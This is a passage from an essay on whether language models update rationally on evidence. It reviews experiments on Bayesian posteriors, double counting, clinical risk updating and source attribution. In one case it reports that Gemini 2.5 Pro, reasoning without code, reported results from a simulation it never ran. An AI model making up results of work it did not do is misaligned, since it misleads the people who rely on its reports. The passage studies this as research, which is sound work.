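| The trace, with the weights and context | Guidebooks, page, invented update | 0.84 | Supported |

The model did the same thing in every row. Counting the trace as evidence gives the least attractive verdict, because a made-up sentence then justifies the answer. The two rows for the context differ only in the prior, so someone who counts only the context as evidence still has to decide how training should affect the prior.

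### Is training evidence or a prior?

Training can be seen as a long process of gathering evidence, which makes the model's low credence in Monday opening a conclusion based on the guidebooks. Another view is that training only sets the model's prior, and its evidence starts with the context.

For an ideal reasoner the choice makes no difference to the final credence. Let D be the training text, E the page and H the claim that the museum opens on Mondays. If P_D is the reasoner's credence after conditionalizing on D, then

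P_D(H | E) = P(H | D, E)

Updating on the guidebooks first and the page later gives the same probability as updating on both at once. The page raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.31, whether we call 0.1 a prior or a conclusion from the guidebooks.

The difference appears when we ask whether 0.1 was a reasonable starting point. If training is evidence, we can criticise that figure, because the press release should have raised it. If training sets the prior, we can criticise only how the model updates from there, unless priors must also meet standards of their own. *BASIL* takes the second approach and compares a model's posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior. A model could therefore pass perfectly even if it started out certain of something absurd.

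Pre-training has something in common with learning from evidence. *Words as Difference Makers* notes that pre-training changes the model slightly in response to each bit of new data, instead of discarding the model when a prediction fails. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) also cites a finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that training can change a model more when a source is likely to help it answer later questions. A sensible reader would also give more weight to useful sources.

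The same paper gives a reason to doubt that training teaches a model to revise its beliefs. The pre-training text and the human ratings used in later training are both fixed, so a model can predict them well without tracking changes in the world. Hofweber and colleagues object that fine-tuning is not a rational process for the model itself. Engineers choose how often a document appears and how far each step moves the weights, so they could double a guidebook's influence without making it any more reliable.

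The baking experiment seems to support these doubts. A person who learned that every document giving 450°F was a forgery would drop the belief, but Slocum and colleagues found that their method still worked on models that knew about the technique. This could mean that the documents were never evidence, or that they were evidence the model handled badly. People also keep believing discredited stories, and we don't conclude that they never had evidence for them.

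Some training isn't evidence gathering. Betz and Richardson, for instance, trained their models further on texts the models themselves had generated. That may make a model's beliefs more consistent, but it doesn't give the model new information about the world.

Different parts of training probably need different answers. It would be odd not to count the guidebooks' opening hours as evidence, since they are specific information from people in a position to know, and the model's answers depend on them. The ability to read a table, or a general expectation that museums close one day a week, is closer to a prior. Engineers can remove much of the specific information and leave the ability to read, as the models trained without names show, but in an ordinary model the two are mixed in the same weights.

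What we count as a model's evidence also affects how we judge its behaviour. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models give their prior a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65 against evidence in the context. Such a low weight looks like a fault if the prior summarises good evidence, but much less so if the prior is an accident of training.

### Answers without the reasons behind them

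Even if the training text is evidence, a model may not have weighed it. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, Owain Evans argues that a model that answers without written reasoning usually hasn't weighed the evidence. GPT-3.5 immediately answered "No" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false. It gave that answer because reliable texts give it and training had increased their influence, not because it had gone through the proof, which runs to well over a hundred pages. The model may give a good justification if asked for one afterward, but that justification didn't cause the answer.

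Evans doesn't think this makes the model a parrot. It combines many people's answers, giving more influence to those that are relevant and that resemble truthful sources, much as an average of many forecasts can beat most of the forecasters. He also allows three ways in which a model might weigh evidence without writing anything down:

- It might recognise a true claim by something like an expert's intuition.
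- It might reason internally while computing the next token. GPT-4 could do a little of this, but had trouble working out which of two people was born first if the years were close.
- It might have drawn the conclusion during training, as a by-product of storing many related facts compactly. Evans finds this unlikely for complex scientific questions, since models trained on "A is B" don't automatically infer "B is A".

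He calls parts of the essay speculative. Fewer answers now fit his description, since many newer models reason in writing before they answer. His argument also proves less than it might seem to, because a model that hasn't weighed the proof may still have responded to mathematicians' agreement, which is evidence. Most people who believe the theorem have no better evidence. In the museum case, the only evidence available was other people's reports.

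Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, extends the point about relying on others to a collective account of justification. Nobody can check everything they believe, so commuters trust the engineers who designed the bridge, and engineers trust equations that others proved. The whole body of knowledge is justified because somebody understands the reasons for each part and the channels between people are reliable. On this account, a language model is such a channel, passing on information that other people have justified without access to their reasons.

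In the museum case, a guidebook writer once checked the sign on the door. The model can repeat the writer's conclusion, but it had no access to the sign and may have no record of when the writer checked it. The model therefore has no justification for "closed" if justification requires reasons it can access itself, though it may have some if a reliable process is enough. Hila thinks a community needs both kinds of justification, and that only the first kind produces knowledge in the full sense.

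This account is too broad as a general description of language models. A model that writes a proof and checks it, as GPT-5.5 did inside Rethlas, does more than pass on someone else's justification. The account fits much better when a model recalls a fact that was originally based on an observation. It also allows the model to have modest evidence, just as a commuter who has never seen the engineers' calculations for a bridge still has good reason to trust it.

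### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers can at least investigate whether an answer came from the context or from the weights. Brink and colleagues trained probes to predict the source from a model's internal states. They needed examples in which only one source was available, so they built a dataset called AttriWiki from 20,000 Wikipedia pages.

Researchers first tested whether a model could produce a name from a passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so that the model had to complete the text from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different name. They collected between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

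A simple probe on the internal states at the first token of the answer scored 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. A slightly more complex probe, applied at the end of the name instead, raised the best score to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording carried some information, but not enough to explain the result.

Without retraining, the simple probe also reached accuracies of 92% to over 99% on two other question sets: SQuAD, in which a passage contains the answer, and WebQuestions, which has no passages. A probe could do well on both just by detecting whether a passage was present, so Brink and colleagues paired questions that the models could already answer with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer word for word, the simple probe's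 score fell to 0.72 and the more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance.

When the context and the weights both contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Nobody has an independent record of which source the model used in those cases, so the reliability of this figure depends on the probe's accuracy. Each model also needs its own probe, and the method works poorly on answers that contain no clear name, which could include the tourist's "Yes".

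### Why a source need not be evidence

Even if a probe showed that "Yes" came from the context, it would not show that the context supported that answer. The result would be the same whether the source was the museum's page, a user's wrong guess, or a stray "yes" in an unrelated paragraph.

It is also unclear how much access a model needs to information before it counts as the model's own evidence. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a paper about agents that keep beliefs they judge to be unjustified, Agolli (2026) distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that it uses to reach or keep conclusions, and information available when it assesses those conclusions. A successful probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal states, shows only that those states contain the information. In one experiment that Agolli cites, a probe separated a model's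 right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, while the model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74. (Guessing would score 0.5.) Whether a model can report where an answer came from is a further question.

Agolli doesn't require evidence to be available for self-assessment. If an internal state represents whether a step of reasoning succeeded, and the model revises its conclusion when the step fails, that is a reason to count the state among the model's grounds. But reliability that comes from training alone isn't enough. A model might have learned to answer "closed" when asked about museums on Mondays, and usually be right, without having anything that supports the answer for the particular museum it was asked about.

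Evidence can also fail to influence an answer. In Williamson's example, a device scrambles a thinker's reasoning, and she draws wildly wrong conclusions about some job candidates even though she still has her evidence about them. Similarly, a model that takes "Yes" from the page may still have the guidebooks' hours in its weights. A probe that traces the answer to the page doesn't show whether those hours should have changed the answer.

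## Matching the evidence

Under the evidence-matching standard, an output is rational if and only if the model's evidence supports it. Even when we agree on what the evidence is, the verdict depends on what "supports" means. Williamson doesn't settle the meaning of that word either, but mentions three ways to read it.

The strictest reading is entailment, which requires that the claim can't be false if the evidence is true. The museum's page doesn't entail that the museum opens on Mondays, because the page could be out of date. "Yes" would therefore fail, as would almost every other answer based on a report. The loosest reading is consistency, which requires only that the evidence doesn't rule the claim out. The page rules out neither "Yes" nor "No", so both would pass. Williamson finds this result implausible for a fair coin, since we don't think it rational to believe that the next toss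 will be heads and equally rational to believe that it will be tails.

On an intermediate reading, evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim probable enough. If the prior probability of Monday opening is 0.5, the page raises it to 0.8, so "Yes" passes with a threshold of 0.75 and fails with one of 0.9. Most experiments use some version of this reading because it is quantitative.

That number is the claim's probability on the evidence, which can be very different from the model's confidence. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson gives the example of a Holocaust denier. If the denier is consistent and blinkered enough, he can do very well on tests that depend only on how things seem to him, yet his claim is not very probable even on the evidence he has. A model could likewise be certain that all museums close on Mondays, and never contradict itself, while being far more confident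 than its evidence supports.

The standard applies regardless of how the model reached its answer or how hard the answer was to reach. If the evidence fixes a probability of 0.36, 0.36 is the right credence even if nobody could work it out without a computer. This makes more sense as a judgement of the output, since a difficult calculation doesn't make a wrong figure any more useful to the person relying on it, though it may seem harsh as a criticism of the model.

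### Measuring the distance

With a threshold of 0.8, a probability of 0.79 fails just as a probability of 0.01 does. Researchers therefore often use a graded form of the standard, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the posterior that the evidence warrants. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(h) × ln(p(h) / q(h))

Here p(h) is the correct posterior probability of a hypothesis h, q(h) is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers all the hypotheses. The unit is the nat. Suppose the evidence warrants 0.8 for "open" and 0.2 for "closed", but the model gives 0.6 and 0.4:

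0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09 nats

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If we score the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, as is done for each predicted token in pre-training, the divergence equals the expected extra penalty for not matching. In the museum example, "75%" is 0.007 nats from the posterior of 0.8 and 0.43 nats from the guidebook-based 0.31.

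KL divergence penalizes a model especially heavily for ruling out something the evidence leaves open. If the model gave 1 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be infinite. Filbry and colleagues avoid this by replacing zeros with one in a million, which makes the divergence about 2.3 nats. They chose the measure partly for its severity, because they consider it worse for a scientist to discard a viable hypothesis too early than to keep a refuted one too long. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

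### Worlds with a known posterior

We can calculate a model's distance from the correct posterior only if we know that posterior. Some earlier work tested only the direction of change. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with and without an accompanying passage. A helpful passage should raise confidence in the right answer, and an irrelevant one should not change it. On science questions, a helpful passage raised GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.986, but an irrelevant passage, taken from a different question, lowered it to 0.861. Checking only the direction is a weak test, though, because a model that moved from 0.50 to 0.51 on overwhelming evidence would pass.

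A stronger method is to invent a small world, write down its rules, and calculate the posterior from them. Filbry and colleagues built such an environment, called ProteinWorld. Each world has eight fictional classes of protein, with fictional attributes and laboratory tests, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. The prompt gives the model a prior over the classes, the exact statistics that connect classes to test results, and the results so far. The model then states a probability for each class. A program called the oracle applies Bayes' rule to the same information.

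A small example has four classes. A test measures an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index and returns −1.47. For the class Xylocorein, this attribute averages −0.78 with a variance of 0.43, so the result is unremarkable. For Nebulase, it averages 0.94 with a variance of 0.81, which makes the result about 29 times less likely than under Xylocorein. The other two classes are practically impossible. Starting from equal priors, the oracle gives Xylocorein a probability of 0.967 and Nebulase 0.033. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, answering without written reasoning, gave 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the classes correctly but was 0.32 nats from the correct posterior. When it reasoned first, it gave the oracle's figures exactly.

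In the full experiment, the models also chose which tests to run, up to six per protein. This complicates the comparison, because a model could draw perfect conclusions from badly chosen tests and still end with little information about the protein. Filbry and colleagues therefore used two oracles. The passive oracle updates on the results of the tests that the model chose, so it gives the credences that the model's evidence warrants. The active oracle chooses its own tests. The model's distance from the passive oracle measures how closely it matches its evidence, and its distance from the active oracle measures how much worse it is at investigating.

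The other environment was the game 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No one can write down the exact probability of every answer for every animal, so the oracle uses the model's own judgements. Suppose the model, asked about penguins alone, gives a probability of 0.9 that a penguin swims and 0.9 that it can't fly. Once the model learns that the animal swims and can't fly, its score for "penguin" should be proportional to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A model with badly mistaken views about penguins could still match the oracle perfectly, so 20 Questions tests whether a model combines its own judgements correctly. Only ProteinWorld tests whether the model reaches a posterior that is set independently of those judgements.

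Both environments assume that the model's numbers behave like probabilities. To check this, Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are fair by the model's own probabilities but lose money whatever happens. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. Anyone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.23 and get back 1.

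They tried 30 such scenarios on each of three models. When the related questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When the questions were asked in the same chat, only 10% of scenarios did for Gemini, and only one scenario did for Gemma 4 31B. The ProteinWorld posteriors each come from one chat, so it is reasonable to treat them as probabilities, though a distance measured in one chat may not hold in the next.

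### With and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues ran five open models on both environments without reasoning, and all five drifted far from the passive oracle after a few tests or questions. On average, the models gave the right answer a probability more than 0.30 lower than the active oracle did. In 20 Questions, the weaker models identified almost nothing correctly by the end.

Three of the models could also write out their reasoning. With reasoning, their divergence on the simpler version of ProteinWorld was close to zero however many tests they had run, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the active oracle. In 20 Questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or calculations that ran out of space. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct posterior.

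The harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so the oracle estimates it by simulation. The table shows one case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the results of two tests. The distances in the last two rows follow from the probabilities above them.

| Class | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
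| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini set the problem up correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then reported results from one it hadn't run. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each class and wrongly ruled out two classes. When it could run code, it simulated a million samples per class and came very close to the oracle. Gemma 4 31B correctly identified that it couldn't run code and didn't invent any results, so not all reasoning models make up simulations.

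The total variation distance in the last row is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The answer that ruled out two classes was better than the one based on a made-up simulation by this measure, but much worse by KL divergence. So even when we know the correct posterior, which output matches the evidence better can depend on how we measure the distance.

These results also affect how engineers should build such systems. A program called BED-LLM asks the model only for individual likelihoods and does the rest of the update in outside software. Filbry and colleagues found that current reasoning models did about as well at 20 Questions when they handled the whole update themselves.

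### Evidence that arrives turn by turn

ProteinWorld repeats all the results in each prompt, but in an ordinary conversation evidence arrives a piece at a time. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested how seven open models handle evidence that arrives this way. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and the researchers took the probabilities of the answer tokens as the models' credences.

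The first of three tasks was to estimate a coin's bias from 100 tosses. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct credence in heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1) / (n + 2), or about 0.25 after 25 heads in 100. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger models' often went too far toward 0 or 1.

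The prompt may partly explain this apparent overreaction, because it asked the model to "Predict the next flip". As Wagner and Abend's coin example showed, a model is right most often if it puts all its probability on the likelier side. The larger models may have output their best guess rather than the credence the researchers wanted.

In the second task, the models were given 50 film ratings from one user and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to, then predict the user's rating of another film. The largest model, Llama 70B, was closer than Llama 3B to the correct probabilities for the user's type (a total variation distance of 0.45 against 0.61), but further from the correct probabilities for the new rating (0.53 against 0.28). Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at inferring hidden facts but don't reliably use them in later predictions.

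Some of this distance arises because the reference calculation used more evidence than the models were given. The prompt described each type by its average rating for each film, while the calculation used the full spread of ratings. Even a model that matched the evidence in its prompt perfectly would therefore have differed from the reference calculation.

The third task had no correct posterior, so the researchers changed how people presented the facts and checked whether the model's judgement changed. They used 100 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 100 medical cases. The final verdict on who was at fault didn't differ significantly between posters who blamed themselves and those who defended themselves. However, models that talked with the poster gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault than models that only read the same facts. In the medical cases, the strongest models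 gave a probability of about 0.80 to how the patient was actually describing symptoms, such as playing them down. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models labelled between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

None of these models reasoned before answering, so the results are best compared with those Filbry and colleagues got without reasoning. One model, Qwen 2.5 32B, appears in both studies and did poorly in both. The results are weak evidence about how newer reasoning models handle a long conversation.

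### How much weight the earlier preference keeps

A model's answer can differ from the posterior because the model gives too much weight to a new report or too little to its prior. The distance from the posterior doesn't distinguish these two errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* separates them with an equation based on the odds form of Bayes' rule.

In that form, the odds after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The museum's page has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so it turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The proposed law for language models has the same shape, with one extra number:

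ln(p(v) / p(y)) = w × ln(q(v) / q(y)) + φ(v) − φ(y)

A message proposes the answer v, and y is some other answer. The model's probabilities for the two answers are q(v) and q(y) before the message, and p(v) and p(y) afterwards. φ is the push that the message gives to an answer, which the law sets to zero for every answer except v. The weight on the model's earlier preference is w. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, because the earlier odds should count once and in full.

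The paper gives the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. Suppose the model favoured 127 over 137 by 9 to 1, and that the report is reliable enough to justify a push of 4 to 1 toward 137. If those are the only two answers in play, the result depends on w as follows:

| Weight on the earlier preference | Odds for 127 over 137 | Probability of 127 |
|---|---|---|
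| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The calculator's answer shifts the model by the correct amount in every row. A model with a weight of 0.20 gives up the right answer, 127, because it has discounted its own good reasons for it, not because it trusts the calculator too much.

To measure the weight w, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to wrong answers to a sum before it received any message. They then put each wrong answer into a message and measured how much the model's earlier preference still affected its final one. This comparison gave the range of 0.20 to 0.65 across nine models. The weight was lower when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). For one small Gemma model, the weight was zero for tool results, so its earlier preference between the proposed answer and the right one made no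 difference to its final one.

The law is only approximate. Messages also moved answers close to the one they proposed, which the simple version of φ doesn't allow.

A weight below 1 can improve accuracy by discounting a poor first guess, but a model that discounts all its first guesses will lose the good ones too. On problems the models almost never solved alone, a message with a wrong answer close to the truth raised the share they got right from 0.004 to 0.156. On problems they would usually have solved, the same kind of message lowered that share from 0.763 to 0.224.

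Some outputs clearly fail to match the evidence. In logic puzzles, models checked a proposed solution and correctly rejected it, but then adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when a message suggested it. The solution broke the puzzle's rules, which were in the context, so the answer fails on all three readings of "supports".

The effects of messages can also compound. If each message leaves 40% of the earlier preference, three leave 0.4³, or about 6%. The order then matters because later messages count for more, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of independent reports makes no difference.

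### Reports that share a source

Suppose the tourist's model finds a second page that lists Monday as an opening day. From even odds, one page with a likelihood ratio of 4 warrants a credence of 0.80. If the second page is equally reliable and independent of the first, the odds become 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94. If it was copied from the first, the credence should stay at 0.80, and a model that raises it is counting the same evidence twice.

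If a model gives its earlier preference a weight of 0.4, and each page favors the same answer by 4 to 1, it would end at odds of about 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.87. It would reach this result whether or not the second page was a copy of the first. The probability is too low if the pages are independent and too high if the second is a copy.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested four commercial models on 2,976 small scenarios. In each scenario, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The dependence among a source's reports ranged from 0, meaning that their errors were independent, to 1, meaning that the reports were always identical. The prompt stated all of these details, so a program could calculate the exact posterior.

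The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source counted, where a single independent report counts as 1.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 | 0.672 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol were almost exactly right. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight, and Luna stayed too close to the prior. When the three reports were exact copies, the correct weight was 1 but Haiku's was 2.9. Starting from even odds, Haiku's weight would give a credence of about 0.86, when the evidence supports only 0.65.

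One remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. For Haiku, this reduced the average squared distance from the correct posterior by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly with independent reports, and their distance rose by 0.044 because they ignored good evidence. Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction but still improved slightly. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the instruction would therefore misjudge which ones it helped.

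Opus and Sol both reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off. This fits the results from ProteinWorld, but Opus and Sol are also stronger models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning.

### A model's earlier judgements

A model's own earlier conclusion can act like a report that shares a source with the evidence. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At several points during a patient's first day, models estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They made the estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with their previous estimate added.

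For the main model, Qwen3 8B, adding the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. It also rose in the other seven models, though by less than one point in some.

In a controlled test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. In a second group of patients, where the model predicted whether each patient would need drugs to support blood pressure, the average increase was 24.5 points.

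Bayes' rule requires a higher prior to produce a higher posterior, so the shift isn't necessarily a mistake. It is reasonable to the extent that the previous estimate contained information the model didn't already have, and here it contained very little. The current data summarised the previous 24 hours, and the last assessment came 24 hours after admission, so the summary covered the whole period on which any earlier estimate was based. Giving that estimate much extra weight counts the same measurements twice. In the controlled version, the previous estimate wasn't based on the patient at all.

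Warning the model that its previous estimate might be wrong reduced that estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. The model also reacted more to bad news than to good. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of that gap existed because many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a smaller gap remained after Zeng and Zhang corrected for this.

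Qwen3 8B was poor at the task to begin with. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The controlled experiment is convincing evidence that an earlier number can distort a later one, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model that reads the data well.

### When nobody has fixed the prior

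In the invented worlds, the experimenter sets the prior, the evidence and the reliability of each report. Filbry and colleagues acknowledge that a correct posterior exists only relative to a prior, which is why they gave every model the same one. In ordinary use nobody supplies a prior, and the model's training may have given it information the evaluator doesn't know about.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how models update on real evidence. They collected 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, a model was given up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Nobody knows the correct posterior in these cases, so they scored each estimate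 against the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low.

The models may not have misjudged their evidence. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, although the original data were not balanced this way. A model that wasn't told this might have had good reason to start below 50%. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but their rankings worse, so the prior was probably only part of the problem.

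Igoe and colleagues also used the weight of evidence, a measure that doesn't depend on the prior. It is the change in the logarithm of the odds. The museum's page multiplies the odds by 4 whether it raises a credence from 0.5 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to 0.31, so both changes have the same weight. They compared weights with outcomes over several hundred hypotheses and found that models tended to overreact, updating more than the outcomes justified.

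This removes the need to agree on a prior, but an evaluator still has to know how strong the evidence is. Hundreds of similar cases can show whether a model's updates are too large on average, but the tourist asked only one question. The posterior of 0.8 assumed that 20% of museums closed on Mondays have a page that lists Monday. If the true share is 40%, an even prior leads to 0.67 instead, and "75%" is somewhat too high rather than slightly too low. An evaluator couldn't tell from the conversation which share is right.

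## Whether a model can tell what its evidence is

To judge the museum answer, an evaluator has to work out what the model's evidence was, and the model may be no better at this than the evaluator. It might mistake its own earlier guess for something the tourist said. It might attribute its "Yes" to the museum's page when it would have answered "Yes" without the page. Conditionalization requires a reasoner to update on exactly what it has learned, so a model that can't tell what it has learned can't reliably follow it.

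### Evidence that settles what the evidence is

Evidence is transparent if it settles what the evidence is. To make this precise, we can treat a body of evidence as the set of possible situations it leaves open, and write E(w) for the total evidence that the model has in situation w. Evidence is transparent if, for every situation w,

E(w) ⊆ {v : E(v) = E(w)}

The model has the same evidence in every situation that its evidence leaves open. If E is its total evidence, then E entails that E is its total evidence, so the model can be certain that E is all the evidence it has.

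Suppose a model's only evidence is that its context consists of exactly a certain text. Every situation compatible with this evidence has the same context and therefore the same evidence, so the evidence is transparent.

Williamson's view, on which a correct museum page gives the model more evidence than an outdated one, has a different result. Call these two situations *right* and *stale*. The evidence in *right* rules out *stale*, while the evidence in *stale* rules out neither:

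E(right) = {right}

E(stale) = {right, stale}

A model in *stale* has evidence that is compatible with its being in *right*, where it would have had stronger evidence. So it can't tell from its evidence which evidence it has. Externalists about evidence accept cases like this, in which someone has a body of evidence but isn't in a position to know that they have it.

Whether evidence is transparent depends on what it entails, which reasoners often miss. A model could therefore have transparent evidence and still describe it wrongly. When a model misreports its context in an experiment, the cause may be an error in how it processed the text rather than a lack of transparency.

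### The anti-luminosity argument

Someone who dislikes the museum result might restrict evidence to how things seem to the thinker, arguing that nobody can be wrong about that. Williamson opposes this position with his anti-luminosity argument. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. To test whether feeling cold is luminous, he describes a man who feels freezing at dawn and hot at noon, warms up too slowly to notice any change from one millisecond to the next, and spends the whole morning considering whether he feels cold.

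1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever the man feels cold, he knows that he does.
2. If he knows at one moment that he feels cold, he still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. He feels cold at dawn.
4. So he knows at dawn that he feels cold, and therefore feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this for every millisecond of the morning, we conclude that he feels cold at noon.
5. But he feels hot at noon, so feeling cold isn't luminous.

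Step 2 is the controversial one. Williamson bases it on the idea that knowledge requires reliability. The man's confidence that he feels cold hardly changes in a millisecond, so if he stopped feeling cold a millisecond from now, he would still be almost as confident, but wrong. In that case, his confidence now is too unreliable to count as knowledge. The same reasoning applies to almost any condition that people can enter or leave gradually, including having particular evidence.

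The main reply, developed by the philosopher Selim Berker, is that step 2 treats the feeling and the judgement about it as separate things, so that one can change without the other. Perhaps feeling cold partly consists in being inclined to judge that one feels cold. The man's confidence would then have to change when the feeling stopped, and he could be reliable right up to the last cold moment. This is fairly plausible for feelings, but defending transparent evidence in general would require an equally close tie between having evidence and judging that one has it.

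Another reason to doubt step 2 for language models is that text changes in whole tokens. The context either contains the word "Monday" or it doesn't, and a network could in principle respond to that difference without error. The argument is stronger for things that come in degrees, such as how firmly the weights retain the guidebooks' hours. If engineers trained the model to forget those hours over thousands of tiny updates, it would stop retaining them at some update, but its reports about what it remembers would probably be nearly the same just before and just after.

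### Context, weights and dependence

A model might not know what is in its context, what its weights retain, or which of these its answer depended on. The context is the easiest to check because the model can copy text from it. The model has no comparable record of what its weights retain, so it can only try to recall a particular fact, such as a museum's hours. If a page listing those hours is already in the context, the page can influence that attempt.

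Knowing what an answer depended on is harder still, because it requires knowing what the model would have answered in a different context. A model that wrongly credits a page in its context for its answer is mistaken about its own reasoning. It is also mistaken about its evidence if evidence includes only the information it used, but if evidence is the whole context, it may still know what its evidence is.

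### Whose words are in the conversation

In psychology, "reality monitoring" is a person's ability to tell whether they perceived or imagined something they remember. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a standard test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair from the user or generated a second word itself. It then had to identify the word's source.

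When the source question came straight away, the models identified their own words 100% of the time. They did less well on the user's words, mainly because they had sometimes failed to copy them correctly. When the question came in a separate turn, Gemma 3 12B was right about only 53.5% of the user's words that it had copied correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, the models went through all the pairs before answering the source questions. In some runs they learned after each answer whether it was correct. The last column here is the simple average of the other two.

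| Condition | Right about the user's words | Right about own words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most words to the user, regardless of who had supplied them. Feedback removed that bias on average but made the models no better at telling the user's words from their own. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B tended to attribute its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. The models' stated confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

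A model that makes this mistake may count its own conclusion as a report from someone else. If it guesses early in a conversation that the museum opens on Mondays and later mistakes the guess for something the tourist said, it will seem to have a second source when it has none. Anyone with a transcript could look up who wrote what, so the model seems to have enough evidence to identify the source but fails to use it. None of the six models is among the strongest now available, and newer ones may do much better.

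### Removing a suggestion to see whether it mattered

We can test whether a piece of information affected an answer by removing it and asking again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used this removal test to check what models write about their own answers. They added a tentative suggestion from the user to each of 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. They prompted the model to end with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on, or "none". They then ran each question four more times without the suggestion.

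- They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer and gave it in at most one of the four new runs.
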